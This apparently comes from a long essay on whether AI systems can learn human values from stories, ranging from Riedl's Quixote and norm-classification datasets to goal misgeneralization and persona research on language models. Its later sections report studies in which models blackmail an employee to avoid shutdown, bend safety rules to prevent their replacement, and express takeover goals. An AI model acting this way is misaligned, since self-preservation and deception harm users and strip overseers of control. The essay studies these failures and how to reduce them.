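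### Stories about exceptions

As Riedl acknowledged, people often tell a story because something unexpected happened, so the norm may be whatever the story departs from. If a friend reports that a waiter threw soup at her, we can infer that waiters normally don't. From such a story, a machine should learn the opposite of what happened. This is a problem if the machine is rewarded for acting like the protagonist, because the acts that make a story worth telling may be the least typical.

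But people also tell stories about unusually good behavior. Suppose a newspaper reports that a taxi driver found $10,000 on the back seat and returned it. A machine that inferred the opposite of what the story reports would conclude that taxi drivers normally keep the money. It might be right about that, but it would be wrong to conclude that people approve of keeping it.

The Prodigal Son works the same way. Nobody expects a father to hold a feast for a son who has squandered his inheritance, and Bex and colleagues argue that such twists make stories about values persuasive. A machine could infer from the surprise the norm that fathers turn such sons away, which is the attitude the parable rejects. A surprise therefore signals that an act is important to the story, but the machine needs another cue to tell whether the act is good or bad.

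One way to avoid the problem is to use stories in which little surprising happens. Riedl mentions children's books and television shows that teach what to expect in common situations, such as a visit to the doctor.

### Goofus and Gallant

He and Harrison later worked with a children's comic that also marks behavior as right or wrong. *Goofus & Gallant*, from the American magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the comic in *Learning Norms from Stories* to train programs to classify behavior as normative, meaning in line with society's expectations, or non-normative.

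They call Gallant the protagonist and Goofus an antagonist, but Goofus doesn't oppose Gallant's goals, and each boy is the main character of his own panels. The boy's name, rather than his role in the story, identifies the good behavior.

Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant comics published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners have changed. They labeled Gallant's actions positive and Goofus's negative, then replaced the names with pronouns so that the programs had to classify the behavior itself. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing. The best program, a version of the language model BERT, classified 90.8 percent correctly, compared with 61.4 percent before it had trained on the comic. Twenty people scored only 81.8 percent, so the program may have learned the comic's particular standards or style as well as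 good manners in general.

Frazier and colleagues tested whether this knowledge carried over to other stories by running the programs on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and on summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. Crowdworkers supplied the correct labels. The last column of the table shows what a program would score by always giving the more common label, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

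| Material | Best score after training on the comic alone | Best score after further training on the new material | Always giving the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% | About 74% |
| Science fiction | 73.1% | 87.4% | About 63% |

A program could match BERT's score of 74.1 percent without reading the plots, because the labels are lopsided. The protagonists in the Bayes example raised the same problem, since most of the 74 percent there came from the starting point. BERT had still learned something, since it scored 0.34 on a measure that corrects for lopsided labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older kind of program scored 74.8 percent after extra training on *Plotto*, but only 0.10 on the corrected measure.

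The tests also left out the hard cases. Frazier and colleagues removed overtly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, leaving 900, and then dropped those the crowdworkers disagreed on, leaving 555. That makes the labels more reliable, but a machine that learned from whole novels would also have to handle the disputed cases.

For *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues also gave the crowdworkers a strange question, asking them to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context. By that standard, the father's feast for the prodigal son would count against him because it is surprising.

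### *Moral Stories*

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, had crowdworkers write stories to a fixed plan. The result was 12,000 stories of seven sentences each, in which the same person achieves the same goal once properly and once improperly. One of them goes roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks |
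| Intention | He wants to tire her out |
| Moral action | He keeps her on the leash and walks her for an hour |
| Its consequence | She flops down exhausted at home |
| Immoral action | He lets her off the leash to run around |
| Its consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control |

James is the protagonist whether he behaves well or badly, so a program can't use his role to tell which. Emelin and colleagues also told the writers to avoid words such as "steal" that would reveal the answer.

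They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, to tell the moral actions from the immoral ones. It was right 79 to 84 percent of the time from the action alone, depending on how they chose the test stories. Adding the norm raised its accuracy to between 87 and 92 percent. Adding the situation and intention as well raised it to between 90 and 93 percent, and adding the consequence raised it to 99 percent.

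Emelin and colleagues attribute the near-perfect score to the writers' habit of giving moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones. The program could succeed just by checking whether things turned out well. With only the action and its consequence, it still scored 98 to 99 percent. Emelin and colleagues suggest that the pattern is mostly true to life, which seems optimistic. A program that relied on it would probably favor the wolf over the crane, because the story ends better for the wolf.

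### Asking for the moral

Researchers can ask current language models what a story teaches. Marcuzzo and colleagues tested this with 709 fables, mostly from the Western tradition, by having models pick each fable's original moral from five options. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 84.8 percent of the time. Its most common mistake was to choose a moral that GPT-4o had written from only the fable's opening.

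The models did much worse when the correct moral was missing and the right answer was "None of the other options". GPT-4o did best, with 30.1 percent. About a fifth of the morals it wrongly chose were ones it had labeled false when asked about them separately. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But newer models are at least as likely to have been trained on Aesop's fables, morals included.

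Hobson and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on texts that weren't written as fables, including summaries of novels and films, personal stories from Reddit and political news. Crowdworkers compared GPT-4's moral for each text with two written by people, and a majority chose GPT-4's as the most applicable for 68 percent of the texts. The preference held in every genre, though it may partly reflect GPT-4's more explicit wording. News articles also have no original moral to check GPT-4's answer against.

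*Lessons Without Borders?* found a similar preference. It collected 588 morals from people who read summaries of 14 novels in 14 languages. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to individual people's morals than those were to one another, but they varied much less between languages. For one novel, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favored widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, over rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. Riedl might welcome this because he wants a machine to learn the most frequent pattern. He also wants it to learn the values of a particular culture, however, and these models tended to give every culture much the same values.

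Even a model that agrees with people may do so for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and language models judge 500 moral cases and give their reasons. The models often reached the same verdicts as most of the people, but they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. For example, a person who objects to breaking promises in itself and a model that objects only to the resulting harm will agree about a broken promise only if it hurts somebody.

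### Stories written to instruct

The highest scores all come from material in which somebody settled the right answer in advance. In *Goofus & Gallant*, the creators decide which boy is in the right before they draw him. *Moral Stories* started from a norm, and the fables came with morals attached. These tests show that a machine can learn to recognize approval when a writer deliberately expresses it. This is useful, and it may be most of what people want from a robot that runs errands. But Riedl's long-term vision depends on novels and films whose creators mostly had other aims.

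*Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* uses language models to draw life lessons from over 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries of novels. A summary is much easier to interpret than a novel, though, because whoever wrote it has already decided what happened and what mattered. A summary of *The Remains of the Day* might state that Stevens wasted his loyalty on the wrong man. In the novel, Stevens is the narrator and avoids admitting this, so readers have to work it out themselves.

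A lesson drawn from a whole plot is also too general to show whether each act is right. A model might correctly conclude from *The Apartment* that self-respect is worth more than a promotion, but that lesson wouldn't settle whether Baxter was right to persuade the doctor not to tell the police about Fran.

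## How a reward for acting like the protagonist can go wrong

A designer who wants a machine to behave acceptably could reward it for doing what protagonists do, or for doing what people approve of. Call these rewards P and A. In their simplest form, for an act a in a situation s,

P(s, a) = 1 if the protagonist does a in s, and 0 otherwise

A(s, a) = 1 if the people whose values the machine should learn approve of a in s, and 0 otherwise

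The two rewards agree about some acts and disagree about others.

| Act | P | A |
|---|---|---|
| The customer in a pharmacy story waits in line | 1 | 1 |
| A thief in the same story grabs the drugs and runs | 0 | 0 |
| Tony Soprano strangles an informant | 1 | 0 |
| Miss Kenton objects to dismissing the Jewish maids | 0 | 1 |

If the training stories contain only acts like the first two, a machine gets the same score whether it learns to copy protagonists or to do what people approve of, so we can't tell from the score which rule it has learned.

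*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two goals call for exactly the same behavior throughout training but very different behavior elsewhere, training can produce a fully competent agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the machine to learn.

### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

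A machine trained on stories may end up copying a gangster because its designers chose the wrong reward, or because it learned the wrong rule from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls only the second case misgeneralization, and tells the two apart by how the bad conduct scores on the reward used in training. Under P, strangling an informant as Tony does scores 1, so the machine is doing what its designers rewarded. Under A, it scores 0, so the machine must have picked up the habit of copying protagonists because it happened to work in training.

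| Designers reward | Machine learns | What it does in Tony's place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | To copy protagonists | Strangles the informant | High |
| A | To copy protagonists | Strangles the informant | Low |
| A | To do what people approve of | Leaves him alone | High |
| P | To do what people approve of | Leaves him alone | Low |

Robbery World is closest to the first row, since Quixote's reward favored the robbery. The last row is also misgeneralization, though a welcome kind. Designers who trusted P would take the low score as a sign of failure and probably train the machine to stop behaving decently.

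Designers can detect misgeneralization by putting the machine in new situations and checking whether its score drops. This test won't reveal a wrong reward, because the score stays high even when the machine behaves badly, so designers have to examine its conduct.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of misgeneralization in agents that learn by trial and error. The best known uses a video game called CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin from the end of the level to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally headed for the end of the level instead of the coin.

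A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily one could miss the problem. The trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13 percent of the new levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50 percent, presumably because the coin is often on the way. A machine that imitates protagonists could likewise behave well much of the time without having learned anything about good behavior, because most of what protagonists do is harmless.

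More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

A few exceptions aren't always enough, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and the coin is away from the end in 1 percent of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may well produce this agent. In their experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for chests to open. Ordinary training went wrong until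 exceptions made up about 10 percent of the levels in two of the three tasks, and about 1 percent in the third.

All of this assumes that the reward stays tied to the coin wherever the coin is placed. P isn't tied to approval in the same way. When a protagonist does something indecent, P rewards it, so adding more such stories would make the machine worse. Exceptions help only if the reward scores them correctly, which requires something like A.

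It is also hard to predict which of two rules a machine will learn when both fit its training. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more. Most of their agents trained on two goals, one after the other, and these agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. If the same holds for stories, a machine trained first on fables with virtuous heroes might still favor protagonists when it is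 later trained on *Lolita*.

Langosco and colleagues expect machines to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy is simpler or provides more frequent feedback. The protagonist is probably simpler to identify than the character who is right, since a program can make a fair guess at the protagonist by counting mentions. Current language models may be less likely to learn this proxy because they have already learned a great deal about what people condemn, but they also learn shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews selected so that all the favorable ones mentioned ambiance and none of the unfavorable ones did. The model learned to predict a favorable review whenever ambiance came up.

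### Whether more stories would help

Invented numbers help test Riedl's reply that frequent patterns will outweigh the awkward protagonists. Suppose that of 10,000 scenes, 90 percent are everyday ones, such as shopping or dinner, and 10 percent have high stakes, such as a kidnapping. People approve of what the protagonist does in 95 percent of the everyday scenes and 60 percent of the high-stakes ones.

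| Scenes | Number | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 |
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,150 | 850 |

A machine that copies a randomly chosen protagonist from a similar scene will go wrong 40 percent of the time when the stakes are high, even though people approve of 91.5 percent of what protagonists do overall. If a mistake in a high-stakes scene does 100 times as much harm as one in an everyday scene, such as a dinner, the high-stakes scenes account for 99 percent of the total harm.

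Collecting more stories doesn't change this, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic bias. An estimate of the approval rate would typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 high-stakes scenes, and by about half a point with 10,000. As scenes are added, the estimate approaches the true figure of 60 percent.

A defender of Riedl could reply that the machine should do what *most* protagonists do in a given situation, rather than copy a random one. That is a better rule, but whether it works depends on how the 400 bad acts are distributed.

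Protagonists' bad acts might be spread evenly, so that 60 percent of protagonists behave acceptably in every kind of high-stakes situation. With 101 stories about the same situation, the majority would then be right about 98 percent of the time, and Riedl's answer would succeed. But the bad acts might instead be concentrated, so that protagonists behave well in six of ten recurring situations, while in the other four nearly all of them do the same objectionable thing, such as beating a suspect until he reveals where the bomb is. The majority would then be wrong in all four, and more stories would only make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

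Real fiction surely contains both wrongdoing peculiar to one hero and wrongdoing that many stories share, though nobody seems to have measured the proportions. Genres rely on conventions, which are choices that many storytellers make in the same way. So frequency probably protects a machine against the occasional peculiar hero but does little about conventional wrongdoing, as in the example of the suspect and the bomb.

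Having people label every scene correctly might not be enough either. Copying and approval disagree in 850 of these 10,000 scenes, or 8.5 percent. Ordinary training needed more than that, about 10 percent, in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, though the threshold for stories could be quite different.

### What a machine might pick up from heroes

A machine rewarded for acting like the protagonist might treat itself as an exception who may break the rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* raised this worry in 2016, remarking that human heroes sometimes do right by breaking all the rules. A film detective who disobeys a boss he suspects of corruption usually turns out to be right, because the writer has made the boss corrupt. An office robot with the same suspicion would usually be wrong, because no writer has arranged for it to be right.

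This is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that a story-based reward produces such a machine. The nearest evidence comes from language models trained on rules rather than stories about heroes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify the harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 to 2 percent when the training documents also explained the reasons for the rules.

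Experiments have shown that agents can repeat acts after the circumstances that justified them have gone, though only in games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Then the researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the ones it already had. The equivalent with stories would be a medical robot that cuts open a choking man's throat with a penknife because a film doctor did so on a plane, even though this man is already in a hospital.

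A machine might also discount harm to minor characters. Riedl points out that stories often skip events that don't directly affect the telling. In a car chase, the hero may drive through a street market, and the film never returns to the people who ran the stalls. P rewards the driving because the protagonist did it, and the film shows no injuries that another part of the reward could penalize. Even A would help only if the people judging the scene thought about the stallholders. Stories do leave out such harm, but it is conjecture that a trained machine would learn to discount it as a result.

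Finally, plots need conflict, so a machine rewarded for following plots with fights in them has a reason to start fights. Robbery World gives a small example: under one version of the story-based reward, John kept showing Sally his gun. It is still speculation that a machine trained on novels would start fights.

### Don Quixote and the shepherd boy

Riedl named his system after Cervantes's Don Quixote, who reads romances about knights and sets out to live like one. Riedl told Science Friday that it was a great name because the character learns a set of values from a set of stories. But most of the novel is about how badly things go when Don Quixote acts on those values.

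Early in *Don Quixote*, the newly dubbed knight finds a farmer flogging Andrés, a boy of about fifteen tied to an oak. Andrés tends the farmer's sheep and is owed nine months' wages. Don Quixote threatens to kill the farmer unless he pays. The farmer unties the boy but says he has no money with him, so Andrés must come home to collect it. Andrés is terrified of being alone with him. Don Quixote assures him that the farmer will obey, because the farmer has sworn by his order of knighthood. Andrés objects that his master isn't a knight. Don Quixote replies that this matters little and rides away, delighted with himself. The farmer then ties Andrés to the tree again, flogs him and leaves him for dead.

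Don Quixote has imitated his books faithfully. A reward computed from romances of chivalry would give him points for challenging the farmer, making him swear the oath and riding on to the next adventure. The second flogging would not lower his score, because it happens after the part of the story he thinks he is in.

Much of Don Quixote's failure here is incompetence, so the episode isn't a clear case of pursuing the wrong goal. Most readers approve of stopping a flogging, and he lets Andrés down because of a false belief about oaths. But he got that belief from the same books as his values, and a machine that copies conduct would have trouble separating them too. He also had better evidence than the books, because Andrés told him what would happen.

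About two miles later, Don Quixote's goal itself is at fault. Nobody needs defending this time, but he wants to imitate the fights in his books, so he decides that six traders from Toledo are knights. He blocks the road and orders them to declare that his lady Dulcinea, whom they have never seen, is the most beautiful maiden in the world. When one of them jokes about her looks, he charges with his lance. His horse stumbles, which saves the trader, and a muleteer beats Don Quixote with the pieces of his own lance.

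A machine that learned from *Don Quixote* by copying the protagonist would copy Don Quixote. The narrator says of the first episode, "Thus did the valiant Don Quixote right that wrong", which would discourage copying him only if the machine could recognize irony.

### What might help

The most obvious remedy is to choose the stories carefully. In 2016, Riedl said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that Quixote's stories had clear lessons and right and wrong answers, and Georgia Tech described the method as best for robots with a limited purpose. Well-chosen stories may be enough for a robot that only runs errands.

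Training a more general machine only on stories with good protagonists could backfire, because P and A would agree throughout training. This would be like putting every coin back at the end of the level. It would be better to keep some wicked protagonists and mark what they do as wrong. Goofus is one such protagonist in the comic that Frazier and colleagues used.

Good examples may not carry over to new situations either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model similar to the company's older o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in fictional scenarios, and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the first copy still gave better answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. But on more realistic tests that involved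 chatting or carrying out tasks, the two copies behaved about equally well overall.

Designers could also combine narrative role with other cues, such as who suffers and what other characters think. This helps most if the cues fail in different stories, but as the Bayes example showed, they may fail in the same ones, because storytellers tend to spare their protagonists.

Contrasting two acts in the same situation is a more promising cue. In one of the tasks in *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a language model reads about a proper and an improper act and must state the rule that the first follows and the second breaks. The model is instructed to leave out incidental details but keep who is affected and any condition the rule depends on. These instructions address two of the failures above, the missing circumstances and the forgotten bystanders. If a model read a version of the Andrés story in which a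 second knight stays until the farmer pays, it might infer that a rescuer shouldn't leave a victim alone with the attacker. This method still requires someone to decide beforehand which act is proper.

When examples fit more than one explanation, giving a model the reasons behind them can affect what it learns. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. A designer could similarly explain that the customer in the pharmacy waits because other people were there first, not because he is the main character. But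 Riedl turned to stories because nobody can write down all of a culture's values, and writing down the reasons for them is no easier.

A machine could instead stay uncertain between P and A, and ask a person when the two imply different actions. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that it should break down a door. Being right gains 10 points and being wrong loses 100. Acting at once scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. If asking takes away one point and the person always knows the answer, asking first scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, so the machine should ask.

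But the machine has to detect its own uncertainty, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that it can. The agent in CoinRun showed no sign of uncertainty when it ran past the coin. In the follow-up study, an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without receiving any rewards there, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. This would be much harder to do with stories, because the alternatives to copying the protagonist are less obvious than a coin.

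Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for the disagreements during training. An automated adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible one, is largest. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In theory, a perfect version prevents misgeneralization across all the levels the adversary can choose from. In the maze experiment, every version they tried worked when only 1 percent of the levels had cheese outside the corner. In a more complicated task, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was inaccurate.

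With stories, the adversary could rewrite plots so that the protagonist does something wrong and a minor character objects. But the method needs a reliable reward in those cases, so people would have to judge them.

Human judgments are the closest thing to A, but they depend on what people can see and when they are asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not improve the answers. Just after his rescue, Andrés calls Don Quixote a good knight and wishes him a life of a thousand years, so anyone who had asked him to rate the rescue then would have recorded a success.

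They meet again much later, in the chapter *Of the delectable discussion between Don Quixote and Sancho Panza, his squire*. Andrés, who has since been in a hospital, explains that if Don Quixote had minded his own business, the farmer would have given him a dozen or two lashes and then paid him. Don Quixote decides that his mistake was to leave before he saw the money, and wants to set off at once to punish the farmer. Andrés would rather have something to eat. He asks Don Quixote never to help him again, even if he sees someone cutting Andrés to pieces.

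## What language models take from the characters they read about

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. It isn't rewarded for acting like the protagonist, and villains' lines count as much as heroes'. To continue *Les Misérables* well, it has to anticipate Valjean's mercy, Javert's strictness and Thénardier's thefts. Developers then train it, in post-training, to write the part of one character, a helpful assistant who talks to users. For a language model, Riedl's question becomes which of the characters it has learned to write will influence how it writes the assistant.

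Language models seem to learn about characters from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one also trained on novels. It found evidence of this learning in the pattern of passages where the novels had most improved the model's guesses at missing words.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. In pretraining, the model learns many personas, or characters with their own traits, values and ways of talking. Post-training then selects one persona and refines it. On this account, every training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

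Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model starts out giving a 95 percent probability to a conscientious assistant and 5 percent to a malicious one. A conscientious programmer slips a security hole into someone's code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one does so 50 percent of the time. If developers train the model on an example with such a hole, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | hole) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

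The model would now write the assistant as probably malicious in any conversation. Real training changes a model in much smaller steps, but something similar does happen. Marks and colleagues describe experiments by Jan Betley and others, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. In the example, both kinds of programmer would comply with such a request about equally often, so the security hole would no longer be evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

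A study of GPT-4o identified the internal feature with the strongest control over this kind of misbehavior. That feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. A model that reads a villain's lines may therefore learn the villain as a role it can play.

In this account, the characters who matter are those who fit the assistant's situation, whatever their narrative role. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues therefore worry about fictional AIs, many of which are bad role models, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is an antagonist, so an agent rewarded for acting like the protagonist would copy the astronaut who shuts HAL down, but HAL may be the better match for a language model playing a computer.

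An example from Marks and colleagues suggests that language models draw on the characters they read about. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it.

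Being the protagonist might still matter, because the plot could change the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model simulates a whole story around the assistant, perhaps one like *Breaking Bad*, in which the assistant is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt without having planned to. This is speculation, but if it is right, starting with a decent protagonist does little to ensure that it stays decent, because many stories are about how a decent person changes.

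### Blackmail, and stories to prevent it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used stories to correct AI models' tendency to resort to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, which Anthropic published in 2025, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the person in Kyle's position.

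Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged this. They now think the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats, which didn't show Claude how to behave when acting on its own with tools. They hypothesize that when safety training leaves such a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story would. They suspect that Claude's expectations of AIs came mostly from science fiction.

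Researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behavior to one particular character, but it doesn't show that the other characters' bad behavior came from science fiction.

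They then tried to change the model's expectations with better fiction. They gave a base model (one that has had only pretraining) Anthropic's constitution for Claude and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by the constitution. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though they hadn't requested stories about blackmail or similar temptations. So stories about AI can improve an AI's conduct, though good examples might help regardless of what caused the misbehavior.

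A second collection of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, describes the AI's inner life. The narration explains what the characters think and feel as they set healthy boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories involve only a trying exchange with a user. Kutasov and colleagues added them to documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With a large set of documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

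Blackmail in almost one test in five is still a lot. Anthropic combined these methods with other training in its later models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same kind of test.

### Right actions and the reasons for them

Riedl wanted machines to learn from what characters do, but Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good conduct do little by themselves. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation much like the ones in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

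They then produced new responses to the same kind of situation with added instructions, such as to be honest or to think carefully about an AI's place in the world, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resists the temptation in both sets, but in the second it more often explains why. In one response from the first set, an AI that inspects fishing boats mostly weighs safety against delays before declining to sabotage a rival system. In one from the second, an AI considers at length why falsifying performance data would be wrong. Training on the best version of the second set reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

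| Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions | Average of three temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning | Average of three temptations | 22% | 3% |
| Constitutional documents and stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

In another set of conversations, the *user* has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, the security architect of an electricity grid is tempted to let software take drastic defensive measures without waiting for human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens in which the assistant itself resists temptation.

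The user's goal drives what happens in these conversations, so if they were stories, the user would be the protagonist and the assistant would be the moral centre, like Dr. Dreyfuss in *The Apartment*. Training a model to play the mentor evidently improved its conduct when it faced the dilemma itself. The comparison is loose, since the model writes only the assistant's part, but it suggests that a character's good conduct can influence a model even if that character isn't the protagonist.

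Li and colleagues also found that giving models reasons helps. In their test of an email agent facing replacement, misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another after training on documents that explained a set of principles and then on conversations that applied them. Neither kind of training alone reduced misconduct nearly as much.

Both results concern reasons given in conversations or explanatory documents, and reasons narrated in a story may work differently. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison between stories with inner reasoning and the same stories without it. They are unsure what makes the stories work. They believe the characters' psychological health matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. They also did not vary the AI's role in the plot.

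### Texts about good and bad AIs

Outside Anthropic, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For some models, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents in which AIs behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. For another, they removed most text about AI, including text about fictional characters like HAL. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against the intended values, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

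| Change to the training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is better evidence for Anthropic's hypothesis than the test with names, because it shows that misconduct falls when the existing texts about AI are removed. Those texts included nonfiction, though, so the effect can't be attributed to fiction alone. The third row is weaker evidence, because adding bad examples made little difference, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the model trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

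The successful documents were mostly short, dense descriptions of what an AI does in a particular situation. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of long stories, and both worked much less well. One was out-of-copyright fiction with kindly AIs added, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented label for a name.

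In these stories the virtuous character was often not the main character. A model may learn less from supporting characters, but the stories also differed from the documents in other ways. Many of their words described scenery and other people, and most of the situations had lower stakes than those in the tests. Tice and colleagues think either difference could explain the result. They also found that a model trained on the second collection did better than the model trained on unchanged text when they told it to act as the virtuous being. It seems to have learned how that character behaves without applying this to AI assistants in general.

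### Results that conflict

Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's experiment, Tice and colleagues' documents made little lasting difference on realistic tests.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how little it can take to undo this kind of training. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the assignments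 changed to favor the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

A charter for hiring crews isn't a moral outlook, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, a company that trains a model on stories about honest AIs will also train it on millions of tasks. If a few of those tasks reward cutting corners, the stories may not do much to stop the model from learning to cut them.

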